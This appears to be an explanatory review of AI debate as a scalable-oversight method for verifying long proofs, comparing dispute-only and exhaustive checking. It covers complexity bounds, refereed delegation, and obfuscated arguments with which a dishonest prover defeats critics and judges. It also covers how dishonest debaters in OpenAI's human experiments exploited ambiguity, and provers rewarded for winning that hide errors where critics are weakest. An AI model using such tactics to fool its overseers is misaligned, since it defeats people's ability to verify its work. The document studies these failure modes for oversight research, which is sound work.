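# Checking only disputed subclaims or checking every step: how reliably can debate verify proofs?

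## What is checked, by whom, and what counts as reliable

In debate, two AI systems argue over a claim, and a judge, either a trusted person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Researchers proposed it for claims that are too long or too hard for the judge to check directly, and a long mathematical proof is one of the clearest examples. One way to verify such a proof is to examine every step. Another is to let two systems argue until they narrow their disagreement to a single small claim, then examine only that claim. Researchers still disagree about whether, and under what conditions, checking only the disputed claim lets through more false proofs than checking every step.

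AI systems now produce proofs faster than experts can read them, which makes the question a practical one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an internal model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean (*Studying proof data with proof theory*, 2026, citing OpenAI's notes on the collection). Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the written one. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version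 could contain errors.

Reading the manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of those in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically well founded, but it has not released the proof. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics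 does not add up*.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe the imbalance between generating and auditing claims with two rates. Let g be the cost of generating one claim with a machine-checked proof, a the expert hours needed to audit one such claim competently, and H the expert hours available in a field per period. Up to budget/g claims can then arrive per period, while experts can audit at most H/a. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, computing costs were below two thousand dollars per problem. A lower g raises the first rate but does not change H.

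On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because some of the revisions were minor (one updated a citation) and the count covers only what somebody noticed in the first two days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects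 most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A closer check of a smaller set of papers found far more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. These preprints may not all belong to the October collection. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The account seems to come from the tool's own developers, so it deserves some caution. It also reports that the main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision, so a mistake in a proof does not necessarily make the theorem false.

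### Lists, trees and graphs

In its simplest form, a proof is a list of lines, and it is valid if each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats checking a proof as a computation that takes T time steps. The computation's transcript is a string of T bits, τ ∈ {0,1}^T, where τ_i is the bit the checking machine writes at step i. If someone reports a wrong final answer along with a transcript, at least one entry in the transcript must fail to follow from what came before it.

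Mathematicians rarely read proofs this way. They break a theorem into a few propositions, each proposition into lemmas, and each lemma into steps that a reader can take in at once. This gives a tree with the theorem at the root and single steps at the leaves. A subclaim is any statement in the tree that supports a larger claim, from a proposition down to a single step.

Proofs also reuse their parts. A lemma from page 3 may support arguments on pages 10, 40 and 90, but in a tree each statement can sit below only one claim. Such a proof is more accurately represented as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each statement to the later ones that use it and never form a loop. *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that translates research papers into Lean, uses a graph of this kind. The three withdrawn OpenAI papers formed a small one, with arrows from the paper that contained the sign error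 to the two that relied on it.

Copying a reused lemma wherever it appears always turns a graph into a tree, but the number of copies can grow exponentially. If each lemma in a chain of twenty uses the previous one twice, the tree contains 2^20 copies of the statement at the bottom, a little over a million. Going from the top to the bottom still takes only twenty moves.

Suppose a proof has 64 steps and only step 39 is false. The root claim is that all 64 steps are valid. Its four subclaims each cover a quarter of the proof (steps 1–16, 17–32, 33–48 and 49–64). Each quarter has four subclaims of four steps each, and each of those has four single steps below it. The tree therefore has depth three, with 4³ = 64 steps at the bottom and 85 statements in total. Four statements are false: step 39, the claim about steps 37–40, the claim about steps 33–48, and the root claim.

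### Judge, prover and critic

The prover, called Alice in the papers, is the AI system that offers the proof and breaks it into subclaims. The critic is an opposing AI system that names the subclaim it believes is false. The judge is a trusted but limited person or weaker model whose ruling on a small claim everyone accepts as final. Theory papers model the judge as a "human-judgment oracle", a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step.

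In exhaustive checking, somebody examines every step of the proof. In the example, a judge who does all the checking rules on 64 steps, finds that step 39 is false, and rejects the proof.

In dispute-only checking, the judge examines only the subclaim that the dispute ends on. For a 64-step proof, the prover first makes one claim about each quarter, and the critic disputes the one about steps 33–48. The prover breaks that claim into four, and the critic disputes the one about steps 37–40. The prover lays out those four steps, and the critic disputes step 39. The judge checks step 39, finds it false and rejects the proof without checking the other 63 steps.

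This worked because the critic chose correctly three times in a row. If it had named steps 17–32 in the first round, the dispute would have ended at a valid step, the judge would have correctly ruled for the prover, and the proof would have passed without the judge reading the faulty step. A critic that picks at random reaches step 39 with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

Debate was developed for scalable oversight, not for refereeing mathematics. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when their tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. In debate, the judge's ruling serves as a reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this formally as a zero-sum game, in which the prover receives a payoff between −1 and 1 and its opponent receives the negative of that payoff. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad proof, the ruling therefore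 also rewards the prover for offering it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A check can fail by accepting a flawed proof (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that fail. Theory papers call a bound on the chance of false acceptance "soundness" and a bound on the chance of false rejection "completeness". Measuring reliability requires both rates, because a judge who rejects every proof has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless.

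Current models already accept flawed proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. An early draft passed twelve separate AI reviews using two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify caught an error, affecting three places in the text, that all twelve reviews missed.

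The chance that an accepted proof is flawed depends on how many of the submitted proofs were flawed, as well as on how often the check passes flawed proofs and fails correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a check passes 10% of flawed proofs and fails 5% of correct ones. If 20 proofs in a batch of 100 are flawed, it accepts 2 flawed proofs and 76 correct ones, so about 2.6% of the accepted proofs are flawed. If 80 are flawed, it accepts 8 flawed proofs and 19 correct ones, so about 30% of the accepted proofs are flawed. The same check can therefore be reliable enough for a prover that rarely submits flawed proofs but not for one that often does.

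Success also means slightly different things in theory and in practice. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a protocol succeeds if it leads the prover to give the correct answer, true or false, on almost all questions from some fixed distribution. A true theorem with a broken proof, like those in the OpenAI preprints before their revision, does not count as a wrong answer in this model, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the broken lemma would count it as a failure.

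A false-acceptance rate measured on accidental mistakes, such as sign errors, may not hold for a prover that was rewarded for winning during training. Such a prover may place its errors where critics are weakest, or produce an obfuscated argument, in which both sides may suspect an error that neither can feasibly locate.

### Three costs

A method of checking can take little work for one party and an impractical amount for another, so calling it efficient means little unless we know whose work is being counted.

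The judge's work is the number of claims the judge must rule on and the effort each ruling takes. In the example, the judge makes 64 rulings under exhaustive checking and one under dispute-only checking. The saving grows with the length of the proof. A tree of the same shape with depth ten has 4^10 steps, just over a million, and under dispute-only checking the judge still rules on one.

The critic's work is the computation it takes to find the false subclaim. The critic in the example makes only three choices, but to make the first one well it must determine that something is wrong among steps 33–48, which may require going through the steps itself. In that case, dispute-only checking has only moved the reading from the judge to the critic. The original proposal for debate, by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and under that assumption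 the amount of work the critic must do doesn't matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption too strong.

The prover has to find the proof, break it down and answer challenges. With dispute-only checking, the prover in the example writes out 12 subclaims, four in each round, instead of all 64 steps, but must still be able to expand any branch the critic did not choose. Some protocols deliberately give the prover more work. In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier design from 2024, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a human could judge, and in exchange an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that design, consider having to write out the entire argument a significant sacrifice.

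### The positions

Defenders of checking only disputed subclaims argue that, by ruling on one small disputed claim, a limited judge can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone, if both debaters are capable enough.

Sceptics reply that a dishonest prover can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest critic cannot find the false one, even when the critic knows one is false.

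Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the critic with an estimator, an opposing AI system that gives each subclaim a probability of being true. They accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments whose conclusions are too sensitive to small changes in those probabilities.

Advocates of exhaustive checking hold that nobody should rely on a proof until a person or a program has examined every step of it.

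## The case for checking only what is disputed

A prover who defends a false result has to keep making false claims at every level of detail, while a critic only has to point to one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on this asymmetry. Their central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. For long computations and proofs, however, there is an exact argument for the claim, provided the critic can find the false step.

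### Following an error down to one step

In a numerical version of the 64-step example, suppose the prover must add 64 fives but adds 6 instead of 5 at the 39th step. The correct total is 320, and the prover claims 321.

In the first round the prover states four running totals: 80 after 16 numbers, 160 after 32, 241 after 48 and 321 after 64. Each quarter should add 80, but the third adds 81, so the critic disputes it. In the second round the prover states totals of 180, 201, 221 and 241 after 36, 40, 44 and 48 numbers. The critic disputes the total for the 37th to 40th numbers, which supposedly add 21. In the third round the prover states running totals of 185, 190, 196 and 201 for those four numbers, and the critic disputes the step from 190 to 196. The judge adds 5 to 190, gets 195 and rejects the total, having done one addition instead of 64.

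Once the critic has named the third quarter, the prover can still move the extra 1 to any of its sixteen numbers, or add 3 too many in one place and 2 too few in another. But if the total is wrong, at least one quarter must be wrong, because four correct quarters would give a correct total. In the same way, a wrong quarter must contain at least one wrong part, and so on down to a single step. The same holds for a proof, since a proof whose parts are all valid is itself valid.

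The critic still has to choose carefully which claim to dispute. The final total of 321 is wrong, but the prover's claim about the fourth quarter is true, because 241 plus 80 is 321. A critic that disputed this claim because it ends in a wrong number would lose. It has to find the step where a correct total becomes a wrong one. An honest prover has an easier task, because whichever part the critic disputes is true, and the prover can support it with more true claims until the judge reaches a valid step.

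In an example from Irving and colleagues, the prover states how many prime numbers there are below a huge number x, and how many of those lie below x/2. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and the critic picks a false one. They keep halving the range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For x = 2^200 this takes about 200 rounds, and the judge also has to do some addition and subtraction.

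Irving and colleagues also consider a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The critic has to name the first mistake, say Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and so accept everything before it. If the objection fails, the critic cannot start rejecting earlier statements one after another. The dispute then narrows to a single inference, which the judge can check from its logical form even without knowing what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and they left it to experiments to test whether people are good at this kind of judging.

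A small experiment in "AI safety via debate" suggests that an honest debater wins more often when its opponent must commit to a claim in advance. Two programs, one honest and one not, argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels to a simple classifier that acted as judge. When the classifier saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer, and 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Recognising digits is very different from reading proofs, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is only weak evidence about mathematics.

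### How far a limited judge can reach

Complexity theory gives a way to measure how much a judge gains from debate. It sorts problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the problem. Growth is called polynomial, and considered modest, if it is no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.

If the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, it can settle the problems in a class called P on its own. If one system supplies an answer that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku grid, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If a second system may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a move that no reply can beat?", and each further turn adds another move or reply to the question. Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many turns and perfect play on both sides, the judge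 can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Because each round halves the number of disputed steps, the computer's memory limits how many rounds a dispute can take. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, so it can run for that many steps before it repeats a state. No judge could follow a run that long, but halving 2^100 steps 100 times leaves a single step. A dispute about the result therefore takes only about 100 rounds, and the prover describes one 100-bit state in each.

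Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that the judge's own ability need not limit what debate can settle. Written proofs don't require such a strong result, because a polynomial-time judge could check one alone by reading all of it, whether it runs to one page or a thousand. Debate could save the judge time on such a proof, but PSPACE is too coarse a measure to show how much.

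### Two servers and a referee

Cryptographers had already used the same idea on a more practical problem, in which a client with a weak computer pays a server to run a program and wants to know whether the answer is correct. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) proposed sending the program to several servers. The client can then determine the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

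Each server's record lists the state of the machine, including everything in its memory, after each step. Both servers start from the same program and input, so if they return different answers, there must be a first step after which their records differ. The client acts as referee and finds that step by binary search. Suppose two servers ran a 64-step program and one went wrong at step 39. The referee compares their states after step 32 (same), 48 (different), 40 (different), 36 (same), 38 (same) and 39 (different). It then runs step 39 itself from the state they agreed on after step 38 and sees which server was wrong. The referee has made six comparisons and run one step instead of running all 64. For a program of a million steps, it would need about twenty comparisons.

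Full states can be too large to send, so each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the state. The protocol uses a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint, so a server can't swap one state for another after seeing where the search is heading. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs that the researchers built and tried on live cloud servers.

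*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the company Gensyn AI, adapts the method to neural networks. The referee first finds the training step at which two servers diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. Because at least two servers do the same work, the total computing at least doubles, but by the company's own figures it stays below ten times that of the original run. Cryptographic proofs of correct execution take at least ten thousand times as much computing as the run.

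The method only works if honest servers always produce identical records. On different hardware they may not, because rounding can make (a + b) + c slightly different from a + (b + c). Arun and colleagues had to write a library that forces every machine to add in the same order, which slowed a small Llama model by around 60%. The problem is more fundamental for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ from the first line, whereas each state of a program determines the next. A critic therefore can't find a bad step by comparing the proof with one of its own, and has to work out whether each step follows.

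The guarantee also fails if no server is honest. If they all return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. If they return different wrong answers, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining answer.

A second, competing system can greatly reduce the checking needed. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a checker who wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate when measuring the truth is expensive, such as when it takes a laboratory experiment. Two competing systems report the measurements. If they disagree, the checker makes one of the disputed measurements itself and from then on relies on the system that was right. A single measurement is enough, whereas with only one untrusted system the checker would need measurements at almost every possible input to reach the same precision. The guarantee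 assumes that one system is honest, but the researchers note that such protocols often seem to hold up when both sides are self-interested and want opposite outcomes. They also point to real-world uses in which participants profit from telling the truth. SPRIG, a market-style protocol for proofs, also relies on payments.

### Keeping the honest side's work feasible

In the prime-counting example, a dishonest prover can make up a number, but the critic has to know the correct counts to say which half is false. With the best method Irving and colleagues knew of, computing them takes about 2^100 steps when x = 2^200, far beyond any computer.

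Doubly-efficient debate is meant to remove this imbalance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to do little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge to do far less. The honest debater must also win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Competition between two debaters gets around a limitation of methods that use a single prover. Those methods let a weak checker verify a powerful prover's work, in some cases by reading only three random bits of a specially encoded answer, but they need an exact mathematical definition of a correct step. When correctness depends on a person's judgement, which the protocol can only consult as a black box, the main theorems behind them no longer hold. Debate is therefore attractive for informal mathematics, where an expert can recognise a valid step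 but nobody has written down complete rules for one.

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, the prover states what the computation looks like halfway through, the critic says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. The judge confirms that each stated halfway point has the right form and then checks the last step.

The second version adds cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. The copies have to give consistent answers, which makes lying harder. With a language model, this only requires asking the model again without the earlier messages. The judge may also read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. The protocol then needs only one round. The prover writes out the whole computation, the critic names one entry and the earlier entries it depends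 on, and the judge reads those and checks the one step. In the 64-step proof, the critic might name step 39 and the two steps it relies on, 12 and 38, and the judge would read those three steps.

The bounds below omit constant factors and are for a computation that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory and sends questions of length l to a human judge. K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in individual judgements.

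| Version | Work for each honest debater | Judge's time | Human rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | at most 1 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | at most 1 |
| Cross-examination, inconsistent judge | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row covers judges who sometimes answer the same question differently. At each step, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then draw the answer at random with that probability, combining random numbers from both sides so that neither can rig the draw. The critic can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the prover might put the chance that a rater finds a clear flaw in some study at 3/4. If the critic objects, raters examine that study, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

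Small errors in many such probabilities can add up, which is why the bound includes K. If no single probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most Kδ. The number of human rulings grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps. Without this assumption, K can be as large as T, and the method would save no work.

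This version accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. About 130 independent repetitions with a majority vote would bring both error rates below 1%. But with K = 1, even a single run needs about 20 million rulings on the disputed step (192 × 150² × ln 100) under the published protocol's constants. Those constants come from a mathematical proof, and nobody has proposed using them in practice. A version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants. Still, the number of rulings can be far too large for people to make, even if it does not grow with the length of the argument.

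Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case closest to checking a proof, in which the prover produces a solution and then defends it. The judge's work is the same as before. But the time limits on the honest debaters apply only once they have the solution, so the bounds leave out the time needed to find the proof.

All of these versions depend on the debaters writing out the full argument in a form that people could check. If an AI system reaches a correct answer but cannot write out its reasoning this way, the protocol does not help. An honest critic also has to go through all T steps to find the error before the judge looks at one.

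### Counting what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (February 2026) introduced a direct measure of how much the judge reads. They model a question as a function f that takes n bits and returns yes or no. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide f correctly whatever the dishonest side does.

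Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute f. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits for the number of that gate and three more for its claimed output and two inputs, so DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which give the location of the disputed gate.

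The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n of them. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

The main result is that a judge can decide a function by reading a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the function belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of extra help fixed in advance for each input length n. The proof that these functions need so little reading applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, the prover also writes out the calculation that the judge would have done, the critic points to an error in it, and the judge checks one gate. Therefore,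 if an efficient debate can decide a problem, a debate in which the judge reads very little can decide it too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an input of a million bits, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. The number does depend on the problem's complexity, though. Twenty is roughly log₂ of a million, which is the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. If the judge's calculation takes a circuit of n³ gates, their formula gives about 63 bits, which is still tiny.

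The measure leaves out most of the other work involved in a debate. It sets no limit on the debate's length, so in the circuit example the prover writes out more than a million gate values and the judge reads only three. It also excludes the debaters' work, since they are assumed to have unlimited computing power. The researchers list limited debaters as an open problem. Because the measure counts only bits, it doesn't reflect how much effort the judge needs to evaluate them. Checking a logic gate takes no expertise, but a mathematician may need an afternoon to rule on one step of a proof.

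### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees require a judge who rules correctly on single steps, or at least correctly on average. If the judge's mistakes are random, having to make only one ruling is an advantage. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps would reject a valid 64-step proof about 47% of the time when ruling once on each step, but only 1% of the time when ruling on just the disputed step.

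Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because if a judge always misjudges a certain kind of step, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards one. A judge who read every step would make the same mistake, but debaters who train to win have a reason to look for steps that cause it. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges and training people to judge better. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether debate still works when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

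The guarantees also hold only if at least one honest debater can locate the error. Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model on both sides. The debaters are then equally strong, but both may overlook the same error, and if the critic raises no objection, the judge checks nothing.

In the examples where debate works best, finding the error takes effort but no special insight. The critic can add up the 64 numbers again, an honest server can rerun the program, and in cross-examination the critic can check the written transcript step by step. In recursive debate over an argument that nobody has written out in full, the critic may have only the prover's broad claims to examine. The critic may then face an obfuscated argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge could take an honest opponent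 exponentially long to refute.

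## The objection from errors that nobody can locate

Anyone shown a proof that 1 = 2 knows that it contains an error before reading it, but still has to find the error. The usual version has about seven lines, one of which divides by a − b after a has been set equal to b, and most readers find that division by zero within a few minutes. If the proof had a million lines, they would be just as certain that it contained an error, but they might never find it.

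Dispute-only checking requires the critic to know in advance where the error is, while checking every line does not. A critic who knows only that some step is false has to guess, and in the 64-step proof the guess is right once in 64 debates.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call an argument obfuscated when both debaters can tell that its conclusion is false but neither can locate the wrong steps. The argument is so large, and has so few wrong steps, that a search is unlikely to find one. The prover is therefore not hiding where the errors are. If it could locate them, a critic running on the same model probably could too.

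### Claiming that a composite number is prime

Suppose a prover claims that 91 is prime, which is false. If 91 is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them must be below the square root of 91, about 9.5. The prover therefore makes four subclaims: 91 is not divisible by 2 or 3, not by 4 or 5, not by 6 or 7, and not by 8 or 9.

A fast test shows that at least one of these is false. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91, 2^12 is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1. Since 2^90 is (2^12)^7 × 2^6, it leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. So 91 is not prime. But the remainder does not indicate which interval contains the factor. With a number this small, the critic can try each candidate and find that 7 × 13 = 91.

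Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. The test needs about two thousand squarings, which a laptop can do in under a second. The prover picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely. A critic that could always tell which claim was false could factor the number, because each correct choice would halve the range, and about a thousand choices would leave only the factor. No known method can practically factor a number of this size, so the critic has to guess, and its chance of ending at the factor is less than 1 in 10^300. Almost every debate ends with the judge dividing RSA-2048 by some number, finding a remainder and correctly ruling for the prover.

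Daniel Filan, interviewing Barnes for the podcast AXRP (2021), raised the reply that the critic should present the fast test instead of looking for the factor. The critic would then have to prove that the test works, and the prover could answer that this proof also contains an error that the prover can't locate. Each side would have given an argument and claimed that the other's was wrong somewhere. If the judge checked a few steps of each argument, those steps would probably all be correct.

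Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The proof that the test works is short, so an opponent who says it contains an error should be able to find the error. Failing to do so counts against the opponent, whereas failing to factor RSA-2048 isn't evidence for either side. The clearer argument wins here because the judge can check all of a short proof instead of part of a long one.

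This reply also works only if the prover's conclusion is false. The main results of the eleven OpenAI preprints still held after mistakes were found in their proofs, and nobody can refute a true theorem. A critic may have good evidence that such a proof contains an error, for example that the same steps would also prove something known to be false. But this evidence doesn't show where the error is, and the critic has no clearer argument for the opposite conclusion.

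A second reply lets the critic test whether the prover can answer questions of this kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post by the team behind doubly-efficient debate, suggests that the critic multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the prover about the factors of the product. The critic knows the factors, so it can catch the prover confidently denying that there are any. This works only if the critic can create a question together with its answer and the prover cannot tell the test question from a real one. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, where creating even one question with its answer is too hard. It leaves open which problems meet both conditions.

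### Experiments with people as debaters

The concern arose in practice during experiments at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, in which people took the place of AI systems. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first of them. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued before judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers avoided questions with much formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work for those, so the results are only indirect evidence about proofs.

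At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. Many rushed. The team switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when judges spent about an hour on one. The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

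The researchers changed the rules each time they found a way for the dishonest debater to evade challenges. When debates were in free text, that debater could ignore awkward questions or pretend not to understand them. Under the new rules, each side supported its position with two to four short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the debate continued on one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate based on the final round.

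Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" could mean the ice with its air bubble or the ice alone, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The team responded with cross-examination. This requires a copy of the debater, so human debaters approximated it by going back to the ambiguous statement, fixing its meaning and replaying the debate from there. Another rule made debaters give up a little of their score to choose which claim to pursue. An honest debater who knew where the error was would win the points back at the end, while a dishonest one with no error to pursue would not.

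By August 2020, judges had five minutes for the final round, and Barnes was looking for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

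None of these rules dealt with errors that neither debater could locate. An early case came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the answer had to be the same for both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, which was arguably clearer. The team did not want to rely on that, because debate is supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments in a field they don't understand.

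Barnes and Christiano later gave a general recipe for such arguments. The prover supports its answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim in the same way, and so on.

The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Let F be a false statement and A any statement with an even chance of being true. The prover claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A critic who knows that F is false but knows nothing about A can't tell which. The prover can split each claim again with another even-chance statement. After six rounds there are 64 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the critic has no more reason to suspect one than another.

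Barnes and Christiano reported that arguments like this seemed possible for every physics question they had been studying, and they published examples for three of the questions. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these arguments except to go through every claim.

The evidence is thinner than later references suggest. Neither write-up reports how many debates the team ran, how often judges were right or how often an obfuscated argument won. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. They had written some such arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is likely to recur in some settings, but Barnes was less confident about her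 own results.

Later experiments with people had better results, but on an easier task. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than when they heard only one side. Debaters could check doubtful claims against the story, so the dishonest side had little chance to make claims that nobody could settle.

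### How it could happen in an ordinary proof

Long case analyses come closest to the example with factors. Suppose a proof divides a problem into 1,000 cases and claims that none contains a counterexample, while a separate counting argument shows that one must exist. Barnes and colleagues describe the general situation, in which one debater can show that an object exists without being able to produce it, and the other goes through the cases and denies each one. If only one case is wrong, a critic choosing at random would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 100 were wrong, 29 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have no better way to find flaws than checking at random, debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small, or that stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

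A cited lemma with a missing hypothesis can cause the same trouble. A continuous function on an interval reaches a highest value if the interval includes its endpoints. Without the endpoints, it may not. For example, on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. If the critic attacks the lemma, a dishonest prover can say it meant the version with endpoints, and if the critic attacks the proof's use of the lemma, the prover can say it meant the version without them. Cross-examination prevents this because the prover has to choose one version before it knows which attack is coming. But in a harder proof, both sides may agree on exactly what the lemma requires and still be unable to tell whether the object in question meets those requirements.

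Some claims are true in all but rare cases. One example is the claim that every number that passes the fast test for primes is prime. This holds up to 340, but 341 passes and equals 11 × 31. Only two other composite numbers below 1,000 pass, so a critic who tried numbers below 1,000 at random would find an exception about once in 333 attempts.

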